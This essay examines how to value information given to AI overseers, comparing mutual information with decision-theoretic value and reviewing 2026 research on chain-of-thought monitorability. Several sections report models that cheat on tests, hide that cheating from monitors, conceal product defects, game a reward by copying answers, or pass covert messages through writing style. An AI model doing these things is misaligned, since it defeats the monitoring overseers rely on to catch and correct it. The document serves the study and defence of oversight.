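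When the overseer is itself a monitoring model, researchers can test that model directly, although a poor prompt may make it look less able than it is. Human overseers are harder to test because nobody can list the rules that a person is able to follow, and the list would change with training, fatigue and tools. An auditor who is given an AI assistant, for example, can use information that they couldn't use the day before. Researchers can measure how a sample of people perform with and without a report, but the results may fall well short of the best those people could have done.

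### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model as the reader. Sun, for example, trains one model to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, trains a second copy without them, and uses the difference in accuracy to measure how useful the explanations are. This is close to generalised V-information with accuracy as the utility. Sun cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's evaluations. But the stand-in has the same architecture as the model it is predicting, so information that is easy for it to use may be hard for a person to use.

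Language models may be good enough stand-ins for people when ranking explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 language models take part in versions of five human studies, and the models' rankings tended to agree with people's. The agreement was sometimes weak, as in a study where healthcare workers used explanations to improve a classifier. There, 12 of the 14 models agreed at least slightly with the human ranking, but only five clearly did.

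Kenny and colleagues compare a stand-in to a pair of badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. The order is guaranteed to be right if the errors differ by less than the true difference, which can be a demanding condition. In one of the human studies, people learning to predict blood alcohol levels scored 63.6% with one kind of explanation, 61.4% with another and 59.0% with neither. A stand-in's errors would have to match to within about two points to guarantee that order.

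Other tests have found much larger errors. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared models with people deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer. The best model was off by 22.5 points on how often people relied on the AI, and by 8.3 points on how this varied between subjects such as maths and law. They estimated that a second group of people would have been off by only 3.5 points on the variation between subjects. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A language model given the same yes-or-no questions matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

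A stand-in can also get a good score without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of the time, which means that giving the correct labels would score about 50%. On several data sets, the stand-ins scored above 70% with no explanations or examples, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the idea of a dentist with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor". The stand-ins got the same average score with both.

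Hiding the category names forced the stand-ins to rely on the explanations, but the best-scoring "explanation" then simply revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend including this trivial explanation as a check, using several stand-ins, and testing more cases where the classifier is wrong. The last recommendation matters most for oversight, because results from a stand-in that already has the right answer are weak evidence of whether a person would notice a model's mistake.

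Agreement with people on past experiments doesn't show that models can stand in for real overseers either. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of an effect but did not reliably reproduce its size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 earlier studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A developer who tested an explanation only on simulated overseers could easily find a benefit that real overseers don't get.

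Hullman and colleagues think simulated participants are useful for exploring ideas and choosing which experiments to run. For firm conclusions about people, they recommend combining a large simulated sample with a smaller human one, and using the human answers to estimate and correct the model's errors. For instance, a company might test a new kind of safety report on 50 real auditors and several thousand simulated ones. If the simulated auditors predicted the real ones poorly, the corrected result would be hardly more precise than a result based on the 50 real auditors alone.

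## When more bits guarantee better decisions, and when they do not

Even an overseer who makes perfect use of every report may do better with one that carries fewer bits. In the invented example, the specific detector carries slightly more bits about misalignment than the sensitive one, but it is worth less when missing a misaligned model means a loss of 50. For some decisions, bits and value are exactly the same, and these cases help explain why the two measures disagree elsewhere.

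### Where bits and value are the same

Suppose the overseer's only job is to state a probability for each possible state, and their reward is the log score. If s turns out to be the true state and they gave it probability q(s), they receive log₂ q(s). When their actual beliefs are p, their expected score is

Σ p(s) log₂ q(s) = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

The KL term, the extra log loss from stating q, is never negative and is zero only if q = p, so the overseer does best by stating what they really believe. Their expected score is then −H(S) before they see a signal Z and −H(S|Z) afterwards. The signal's value is the difference:

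H(S) − H(S|Z) = I(S;Z)

The sensitive detector, for example, raises the expected score from −0.081 to −0.048, a gain of 0.033, which is also its number of bits.

*Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) shows that the log score follows from fairly mild conditions, and a blog post with the same title goes through the argument. A scientist has to report a probability distribution q for an unknown quantity. The score should be proper, so that only an honest report gets the best expected score. It should also be local, so that the only reported probability it uses is q(s), the one given to the true value s. Any sufficiently smooth score with both properties must have the form A log q(s) + B(s). The B term has the same average before and after the experiment, so it cancels, and the value of the experiment is A times its mutual information.

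According to the post itself, locality is harder to justify than honesty. Requiring it also excludes no scoring rules when an overseer is asking whether a model is misaligned. That question has only two possible answers, so the probability given to the true one determines the probability given to the other, and every score is local. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error in a stated probability, is therefore proper, smooth and local, like the log score, but it values signals differently.

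Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the same equality in gambling. His gambler gets tips over a private wire about baseball games between evenly matched teams, and can still bet at even odds. If the tips are always right, each one carries one bit, and he can double his money every game by betting all of it. If they are right only 90% of the time, betting everything would maximise his expected wealth, but he would eventually go broke. He does better in the long run by betting a fixed share ℓ of his money. If a tip is right with probability q, his money grows at a rate, in doublings per game, of

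G = q log₂(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − ℓ)

This growth rate is highest when ℓ = 2q − 1, where it equals the mutual information between the tip and the result. If the tips are right 90% of the time, he should bet 80% of his money on each game, and his money then grows by about 45% per game, or 0.53 doublings.

Kelly also described a gambler for whom this fails. His wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he can't reinvest his winnings, so he should maximise his expected winnings. A tip that is right 90% of the time is then worth 80 cents a week, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth 20 cents. The better tip is worth four times as much, though it carries 18 times as many bits. Kelly complained that engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise the transmission of information without any analysis to justify it. An overseer who must either deploy a model or hold it back is in much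 the same position as the gambler, because they can't adjust the size of the bet.

Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010), in *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, extended the link between bits and money to a much wider group of investors, those who avoid anything that might ruin them and choose among investments that look unattractive without further information. If every such investor would refuse to buy the signal with more bits at some price, every one of them would also refuse the signal with fewer bits at that price. The result is about the group as a whole, so a single investor with few options may still prefer the signal with fewer bits. It also does not cover the overseer who faces a loss of 50, even though fear of ruin seems the right attitude to a dangerous model. That overseer deploys the model without any report, whereas these investors stay out of the market unless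 a signal gives them reason to invest.

How the investors rank the two detectors also depends on what they believed beforehand. In the invented example, the specific detector carries more bits when the chance of misalignment starts at 1%. If it started at 10%, the sensitive detector would carry more, with 0.27 bits to the specific one's 0.19.

### When one signal is better for every decision

Blackwell's theorem (*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, 1953) states that one signal does at least as well as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

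If one signal can be produced by adding noise to another, the original is at least as useful for every decision, because someone who has it can add the noise themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the noisier one. The converse is also true, but harder to prove. If no amount of processing can turn one signal into another, the other signal is more useful for some decision.

In these cases, ranking signals by bits gives the same order as ranking them by value, because a garbled signal can't carry more bits than the original. In the invented example, anyone with the perfect alignment report could imitate either detector by adding mistakes at the right rate. The perfect report is therefore at least as useful as either detector to every overseer, whatever their stakes, and it also carries the most bits about misalignment.

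Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way, as Cabrales and colleagues point out, and the two detectors are one such pair. Someone with only the specific detector's results could try to imitate the sensitive one by keeping every flag and adding flags at random to 5% of the other models. This would match the sensitive detector's false alarm rate but catch only 52.5% of misaligned models instead of 90%. Someone with only the sensitive detector's results couldn't imitate the specific one either, because to avoid all false alarms they would have to ignore every flag and would catch nothing.

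Two signals can carry the same number of bits but differ in value. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) compares two tests for a pair of equally likely states. Each test always identifies one state correctly and identifies the other 90% of the time, but the state that is always identified differs between the tests. If a correct decision is worth 2 in one state and 1 in the other, the test that always identifies the more important state gives an expected utility of 1.45, and the other gives 1.40.

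Their main example goes further. In an oversight version of it, a model may be harmless, have a fault that retraining would fix, or have a fault that only a rollback to an earlier version would fix. The overseer must choose between retraining and rollback, and scores 1 for fixing a fault and 0 otherwise, so the choice makes no difference if the model is harmless.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
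| Chance of a warning if harmless (3/8 of models) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Chance of a warning if retraining is needed (3/8) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of a warning if rollback is needed (1/4) | 1 | 1 |
| Bits about the model's condition | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Expected utility with the test | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Test B carries more than twice as many bits as test A, but it doesn't improve the overseer's result here, because an overseer who always chose retraining would also get 0.375. More than 80% of its bits are about whether the model is harmless, which doesn't affect the choice. When it gives a warning, the two faults are equally likely, so the overseer still doesn't know which remedy to use.

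Rauh and colleagues also conclude that a signal like test B carries more bits than one like test A, whatever the starting probabilities are. That conclusion is wrong because their proof assumes a fixed relationship between the signals, but that relationship changes with the starting probabilities. For example, if the overseer knew the model wasn't harmless and thought the two faults equally likely, test A would carry 0.46 bits and test B 0.19.

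Their broader point is still correct, and earlier work had already established it. One signal can carry more bits than another whatever the starting probabilities and still be worse for some decisions. Suppose a cautious test gives the right answer about a model 70% of the time and otherwise gives no answer, while a decisive test always answers and is right 90% of the time. Each test's rates are the same for aligned and misaligned models. The cautious test carries more bits whatever the initial chance of misalignment. If that chance is 50%, it carries 0.70 bits and the decisive test carries 0.53. But an overseer who has to guess when the cautious test gives no answer will be right only 85% of the time, so the decisive test is better if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An overseer who could postpone the decision with little harm might prefer the cautious test.

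### Two detectors that change places

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that each of the two detectors in the invented example is better for some decision. Changing only the loss from deploying a misaligned model can reverse which detector is better. As before, deploying an aligned model is worth 1, and the overseer deploys if the chance of misalignment is below a threshold that falls as the loss rises.

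| Loss from deploying a misaligned model | Overseer's threshold | Value of sensitive detector (0.033 bits) | Value of specific detector (0.035 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 12.4 | 7.5% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.44 | 0 |

When the loss is 5, a flag from the sensitive detector leaves the chance of misalignment at 15.4%, below the threshold, so the overseer ignores the flag. As the loss rises, the misaligned models that only the sensitive detector catches eventually matter more than its false alarms. It catches an extra 0.4% of all models and raises false alarms on 4.95%, so the two detectors are equally useful when 0.004 times the loss equals 0.0495, which happens at a loss of about 12.4.

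At a loss of 500, the overseer would hold the model back without a report, so a detector is useful only if its result can reassure them enough to deploy. If the sensitive detector raises no alarm, the chance of misalignment falls to 0.11%, which is low enough. It falls only to 0.5% when the specific detector raises no alarm, so with that detector the overseer holds the model back whatever the result. The number of bits stays the same in every row.

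Accuracy is no better as a guide. With the sensitive detector, the overseer is right 99% of the time, the same as when guessing that every model is aligned. Treating every flag as proof of misalignment would lower this to 95%. The specific detector raises accuracy to 99.5%. Someone choosing tests by accuracy would therefore reject the sensitive detector as useless, although it is worth 0.40 when the loss is 50.

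Measuring understanding by accuracy assumes a particular decision problem. *Changes in Utility as Information* describes a decision-maker who must name the true state and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The information in a signal is then the average increase in the probability of the most likely state. This is a reasonable measure if all mistakes are equally bad, but missing a misaligned model is usually much worse than a false alarm.

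### Which decisions a measure stands for

The log score and accuracy both come from decision problems, and Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show which other measures do. They call a measure of the information in a piece of news valid if it equals the value of that news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news never contains negative information, news that doesn't change beliefs contains none, and the order in which people receive several pieces of news doesn't change the expected total information.

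Some natural measures fail this test. Suppose a company pays an auditor according to how far each report moves the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment, which starts at 50%. A report that settles the question moves the estimate by 50 percentage points. But the auditor could first release a preliminary report that moves it to 25% or 75%, and then settle the question. The two reports would move it by a total of 62.5 points on average, so the auditor would earn more for the same findings. Paying for the square of each change removes this advantage. Under fairly general conditions, Frankel and Kamenica prove that valid measures are the only payment rules that never give someone selling information a reason to delay it.

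Mutual information passes their test on average, but the fall in entropy fails it for individual pieces of news. A flag from the sensitive detector raises the entropy of the overseer's beliefs, so by that measure it would provide negative information. The valid measure with the same average is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. It gives about 0.42 bits for a flag and about 0.01 for a quiet reading. Flags are rare, but by this measure they account for nearly three-quarters of the detector's mutual information. That share is closer to their importance for the decision, since they provide all of the detector's value when the loss is 50.

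However, no decision problem with finite utilities has entropy as its expected loss from uncertainty. The log score has this expected loss only because its penalty has no limit, so someone who gives the true state a probability of zero gets a score of minus infinity.

When there are only two states, any decision problem breaks down into simple ones with a single threshold r, and Frankel and Kamenica use this to show exactly which stakes mutual information represents. To get a signal's mutual information in nats, we can calculate its value at each threshold, with the stakes scaled so that benefit and harm add up to 1, and then add these values together using the weights

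1 / (r(1 − r))

A 2% threshold gets a weight of about 51, while a 50% threshold gets a weight of 4. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

These weights explain why the detectors provide nearly the same number of bits. The sensitive detector is better when the overseer's threshold is between about 0.1% and 7.5%, and the specific one is better above that. Mutual information weights low thresholds so heavily that the two detectors' advantages almost cancel. With equal weights, the specific detector is worth nearly four times as much as the sensitive one, because the range of high thresholds is much wider.

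Ranking tests by mutual information means making an assumption about the stakes, even though the calculation doesn't require anyone to state them. It amounts to averaging over overseers with every possible threshold, in proportions set by the logarithm. That may be a sensible compromise if nobody knows who will use a test or what for, but it is hard to defend for a company that knows its threshold is about 2%.

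An overseer who is unsure of the threshold can compare tests across a range of thresholds, much as *Explanations are a Means to an End* uses a grid of scoring rules to approximate Blackwell's ranking of explanations. If the tests' ranking changes within that range, no single number can show which is better, and the overseer has to decide which thresholds matter.

### A limit that rises with the stakes

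Bits do put an upper limit on value. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that reading a model's chain of thought can't raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by more than √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the reasoning and the property it is looking for, given the prompt. The same kind of argument works for any decision problem if we multiply by the range of possible utilities:

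V(Z) ≤ (highest utility − lowest utility) × √(2 I(S;Z))

A signal can improve a decision only by changing the overseer's beliefs, and a signal that carries few bits about the state can't change those beliefs much on average. A change in belief can affect expected utility at most in proportion to the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. A signal that carries no bits about the state therefore has no value in any decision about it.

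For the sensitive detector, 0.033 bits is about 0.023 nats. With utilities from −50 to 1, the range is 51, and the limit is

51 × √(2 × 0.023) ≈ 11

The detector is worth 0.40. A tighter version of the proof halves the limit to about 5.5, which is still more than ten times the value of perfect information.

The limit becomes looser as the stakes rise. If deploying a misaligned model meant losing a million, the limit on the detector's value would be more than 200,000. But the detector would be worth nothing, because the overseer would hold the model back whatever the result. The expected value of perfect information would be a much tighter limit, at only 0.99.

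A low bit count is weak evidence that a safety test is useless, because a tiny amount of information about a rare disaster can be worth having. The limit could in principle justify ignoring a signal that carries few enough bits, but no realistic evaluation could measure an amount that small. With a loss of 50, an overseer who wanted to be sure of giving up less than 0.01 by ignoring the signal would have to show that it carried less than about 0.00000002 nats.

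### Relevant and irrelevant bits

A large number of bits may be no use either if they are about the wrong thing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues give a formula that separates the two kinds. Let X be a prompt, Z the model's chain of thought, O its output and Y the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether the output is code that cheats on its tests. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, apart from any independent randomness in the judgement, then

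I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left-hand side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does. The first term on the right is the part relevant to the monitor, and the last is what the reasoning reveals about the rest of the output.

The proof applies the chain rule in two ways to I(O,Y;Z|X), the information that the reasoning carries about the output and the property together. Starting with the output gives I(O;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|O,X). The second term is zero because someone who has seen the prompt and the output learns nothing more about the property from the reasoning. Starting with the property gives the right-hand side of the formula.

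Suppose a coding model writes in one of 1,024 equally likely styles and, independently of its style, cheats 1% of the time. If its reasoning reveals only the style, it carries 10 bits about the output, all of them in the last term, and a monitor looking for cheating learns nothing. If the reasoning instead reveals only whether the model will cheat, it carries just 0.081 bits about the output, but all of that information is relevant, and the monitor can catch every case.

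Neither term on the right can be negative, so reasoning that carries no information about the output can't carry any about the property. The reasoning must therefore carry some information about the output to help a monitor that already has the prompt. The style example shows that this isn't enough. Even information about the property may be too weak to change the monitor's answer, as the sensitive detector's was for an overseer who only wanted to be right as often as possible. Such reasoning would provide no benefit by the paper's measure, accuracy, but an overseer who lost 50 from each missed case could still find it very useful.

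The result also qualifies an earlier finding that monitors do better on tasks where a model needs to reason in writing. If the model can't do the task without its chain of thought, the reasoning must carry information about the output, so the necessary condition holds. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues note that the condition can also hold when the reasoning only justifies an answer or repeats parts of it.

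The formula has a more serious limitation for anyone worried about misalignment, because it requires the property to depend on the output and the prompt alone. A model that writes safe code because it suspects a test may produce exactly the same code as an aligned model. If Y is the model's aim, its reasoning could reveal something about Y that the output doesn't, and I(Y;Z|O,X) would no longer be zero. The formula then becomes

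I(O;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|O,X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The reasoning no longer has to carry any information about the output. In an extreme case, every model would give the same safe answer to a prompt, and only the misaligned ones would write in their reasoning that they were waiting until nobody was watching. The reasoning would then carry no bits about the output and all 0.081 bits about whether a model is misaligned.

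## Whether the overseer must say in advance what to look for

An overseer must choose to look for misalignment before measuring those 0.081 bits, and must also estimate the harm from each mistake before calculating their value. These requirements are reasonable for a known danger, such as code that cheats on its tests, but people who oversee new AI systems also worry about dangers nobody has thought of yet.

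In the invented example, the style report has no value for the deployment decision, so an overseer who requested only information useful for that decision would not have requested it. Suppose investigators later discover that copies of the model use one of the 1,024 styles to pass messages to each other. The style report would have shown immediately whether the model was using that style. Defenders of mutual information can therefore argue that overseers should collect information before they know how they will use it.

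Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the chain of thought in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They write that the chain of thought is appealing partly because it may help monitors notice "unknown unknowns". Researchers can't collect labelled examples of a problem they haven't imagined, so they can't train a model to reveal it. The paper borrows a strategy from research on how neural networks represent data, which is to keep as much information as possible when nobody knows what it will be used for.

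Ordinary training doesn't do this. It shapes a model's reasoning to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and a monitor then reuses the reasoning for something else. To show what can go missing, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to answer difficult science questions correctly with shorter reasoning. After 200 training steps, another model's average rating of how easy the reasoning was to monitor had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training to increase mutual information between reasoning and output recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. (Simply rewarding longer reasoning was a competitive alternative here, though not in the paper's other experiments.)

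### Adding bits without losing any

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers gives a formal version of the argument. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training adds information about the output to the reasoning and removes none, the reasoning can't become less useful for monitoring any property of the output, and must become more useful for monitoring at least one. This is close to the easy half of Blackwell's theorem.

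The condition is strong because total bits can rise while important ones disappear. A chain of thought could stop revealing whether the model will cheat, which is worth 0.081 bits in the invented example, and start revealing its writing style, which is worth 10. Rewarding total bits would strongly favour this change. Collecting information for unlisted dangers could therefore make a listed danger harder to see, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

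### Three ways to cheat

To use mutual information as a reward, Anwar and colleagues needed a score for each attempt at a task. They had the model make 16 attempts at every prompt, each with its own chain of thought z and output o. They then compared how probable the output was given its own reasoning with how probable it was, on average, given the reasoning from all 16 attempts:

score = log₂ [ π(o|x,z) / average of π(o|x,z′) over the 16 attempts ]

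The model being trained supplies the probabilities π. If an output follows from its own reasoning and would be very unlikely after any of the other 15 chains, the score is 4 bits, the maximum. If all 16 chains lead to the same output, the score is zero. The researchers divided the score by the length of the output so that longer outputs wouldn't score higher.

They trained small models, with seven billion parameters, on three tasks that offered an easy way to cheat.

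| Task | What earned the reward | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing two visible tests | Write code that works only for those tests and fails a third, hidden one |
| Mathematics | The correct answer or any negative number | Give a negative number |
| Lean | A statement that the proof checker Lean accepts | Write something trivially true instead of translating the theorem |

The researchers first trained the coding model on examples of cheating, and put hints about negative numbers in the instructions for the mathematics task. The experiments therefore show what happens once a model has found a trick, but not how often it would find one unaided.

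There were four reward settings. The first rewarded only task performance. The second added a bonus whenever a monitor read the reasoning and judged the attempt honest, which gave the model an incentive to fool the monitor. The third kept that bonus and added the mutual information score. The fourth replaced the score with a reward for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict. This last setting served as a best case, because it requires researchers to know the correct verdict for every attempt.

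In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the models were rewarded only for the task. The models wrote genuine-looking reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the trick. The bonus for looking honest made this worse on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to hide its cheating and resumed it.

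Adding the mutual information score kept the monitor's accuracy high. The coding model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model still cheated, but much less. On coding and mathematics, the monitor's final accuracy was close to the best case, even though the score didn't require anyone to define cheating.

The reasoning that hid the cheating was also easy to read. A judge model rated the reasoning at least 3.9 out of 4 for legibility on every task, with or without the score. Coverage, meaning how completely the reasoning explains the output, varied much more. With the bonus for looking honest, adding the score raised coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 on coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean.

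### When the measure becomes the reward

To serve as a measure, mutual information should rise and fall with the monitor's accuracy. The researchers calculated how closely the two moved together during training.

| Task | Reward | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task and monitor | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Coding | Task, monitor and mutual information | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 0.48 | 0.87 |
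| Mathematics | Task, monitor and mutual information | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Lean | Task, monitor and mutual information | −0.04 | −0.42 |

As the coding and mathematics models learned to hide their cheating, mutual information fell along with the monitor's success at catching it, so it was a good warning sign. But these correlations follow single models over time. They don't show that a model with higher mutual information than another has reasoning that is easier to monitor.

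The correlation mostly disappeared once the score became part of the reward. This is partly a sign of success, because if both quantities stay high, there is little variation left to correlate. But an overseer who watched the score during this kind of training would learn little about how well the monitor was doing. In Lean, the rank correlation was only 0.33 even when the model was rewarded for the task alone. Lean is also the most realistic of the three tasks, because there is no easy and reliable way to check whether a translation is faithful.

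A model could also try to raise the score directly, for example by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no cases of this in the three tasks, perhaps because the models had no information about how the score worked. They therefore trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with three versions of the instructions. The first didn't mention the score, the second said that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and the third described the formula and how to exploit it.

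| Instructions | Score | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Openly trying to game the score | Coverage (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.81 |
| General hint | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% | 3.52 |
| Full description | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% | 3.81 |

In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that a direct match "yields high MI". Describing the score to the model didn't cause the copying by itself. When the model got the full description but was rewarded only for the task, just 2% of its reasoning contained two or more copies.

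The researchers conclude that attempts to game the score were rare and made no meaningful difference to it. That seems a little generous, because the score was 26% higher with the general hint than with no hint, while coverage was lower. An overseer who saw only the score would have thought the reasoning had improved.

Copying the answer into the chain of thought can raise the score only so far, because the score compares each chain of thought with the others. If all 16 attempts reach the same answer, stating it ten times in each adds nothing to the score. Varying the answers would be more effective. On a question with four options, a model that always works out the correct one scores zero, while a model that picks an option at random and states it scores about 2 bits. The researchers looked for this strategy and found that outputs were about as similar to one another under all three sets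 of instructions. Rewarding correct answers also discourages guessing, but training on the score alone would not.

### Reasoning that means the opposite

Even a real increase in mutual information may not help a monitor. Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks and writes one of two plans before each one.

| Plan in the chain of thought | What a candid model does | What an inverted model does |
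|---|---|---|
| "I'll write a general solution" | Solves the problem | Cheats |
| "I'll hard-code the answers" | Cheats | Solves the problem |

For both models, the plan determines whether the code will cheat, so it carries one full bit of information. A monitor that takes the plan literally is always right about the candid model and always wrong about the inverted one. Someone who knew about the inversion could correct for it, but the score is the same whether or not anyone knows about it.

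Limiting how much training can change a model's outputs wouldn't prevent the inversion, because both models cheat half the time. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead limits how much training can change the output that follows a given chain of thought. The size of a change is its χ² divergence from the original model:

χ² = Σ π_new(o|x,z)² / π_old(o|x,z) − 1

Suppose the original model cheats 10% of the time after promising a general solution. If the new model always cheats after making that promise, the divergence is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. The limit in the paper's coding experiment was 0.4, which would allow the rate of cheating after that promise to rise only to about 29%. A model can still change which plans it writes, but changing what it does after writing a given plan increases the divergence.

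The experiment began with a model that had already learned to cheat and to hide the cheating from a monitor. The researchers then trained it on mutual information, with no reward for passing tests and no feedback from a monitor. In most runs they also capped the score, so that improving the most informative quarter of the attempts at each prompt earned nothing extra. The table shows averages over three to five runs for each kind of training.

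| Training | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass all tests | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Capped score, no limit on meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Capped score with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Uncapped score with the limit | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

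Without the limit, the monitor caught more than half of the remaining cheats, but it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the other programs. The model also became much worse at coding, with only about 31% of its programs passing even the visible tests, down from 97.5%. Rewarding bits alone does nothing to keep a model writing programs that work.

With the limit, the monitor caught fewer cheats but raised far fewer false alarms, and the share of fully correct programs more than quadrupled. Longer reasoning explains little of this, because a model rewarded only for length wrote about as much, yet the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats.

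The original model often proposed a general solution in its reasoning and then hard-coded the answers, and the limit on changed meanings tends to preserve that misleading link. The model's programs improved mainly because it learned to write different reasoning, which the original model would already have followed with correct code. The researchers found this by combining the reasoning of one version of the model with the code-writing of the other. The paper calls this change replacement, and the score rewards it as much as revelation, where a model behaves as before but discloses what it is doing.

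An overseer can't rank the two capped versions without knowing how bad each kind of mistake is. From the averages in the table, missed cheats were about 5% of all programs without the limit and 17% with it, while false alarms were about 18% and 3%. If a missed cheat is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, the version without the limit does less harm, leaving aside its loss of ability. Yet the monitor's verdict gives less information about cheating in that version, about 0.04 bits compared with 0.12 with the limit. The researchers could train the models without defining a danger, but an overseer would have to say how bad each mistake is before choosing between them.

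The method also worked on other kinds of danger. One model had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and to hide its reasoning about doing so. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time before training with the limit and 24.5% after. The monitor caught 93.1% of its denials after this training, up from 39.5%. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors and a simple probe of the model's internal activity became better at predicting, from part of the reasoning, whether the final response would be safe.

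### Influences the reasoning leaves out

All of these dangers show up in the model's final output. In other cases the output is harmless, and the worry is why the model produced it. For instance, a wrong answer on a test of dangerous knowledge does no damage, but it matters a great deal whether the model gave it on purpose.

Researchers have hoped that monitors could detect such reasons on hard tasks, where a model must write out its reasoning to reach its answer. On these tasks, the model can't have chosen its answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards to justify it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this hope by checking whether models mention the facts that influence them.

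One task was to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model, Qwen3-8B, still gave the correct diagnosis. If the model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, at least (50 − 40)/50, or a fifth, of its correct answers depend on that fact, so its reasoning should mention the fact's influence in at least a fifth of them. The researchers counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it.

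The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a factor. A language model checked this and counted a fact only if the reasoning used it, because models often repeat all the patient's details at the start. For each apparent failure, the researchers read ten examples themselves and agreed with every label.

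The model may have needed its reasoning for other parts of the problem and taken the patient's sex into account only at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the fact, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So the facts influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning, even though the model didn't acknowledge them there.

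Mutual information has a serious problem as a defence against unlisted dangers, because it measures only what the reasoning adds to the prompt's information about the output. Suppose the reasoning ends by naming the diagnosis that the model then gives. It already contains all the information about the output that the prompt lacks, so adding "I favoured this because the patient is a woman" can't raise the score. Anwar and colleagues accept that their analysis may not apply to properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as whether it can detect that it is being tested.

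Training might still help indirectly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that on the coding and customer-service tasks, the reasoning influenced the output more after training and agreed with it more often. But the patient's sex had its effect through reasoning that was already influential, so more influential reasoning wouldn't necessarily disclose such an effect.

Bürger and colleagues studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Their test also can't show when a fact had no influence, so a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact mattered. They suspect monitoring will become reliable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to what the monitor is looking for, but they haven't tested this.

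### Training against a named danger

The obvious alternative is to name the danger and train the model to avoid it. One way this can go wrong occurred at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the company's account of its safety work, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

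The training run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

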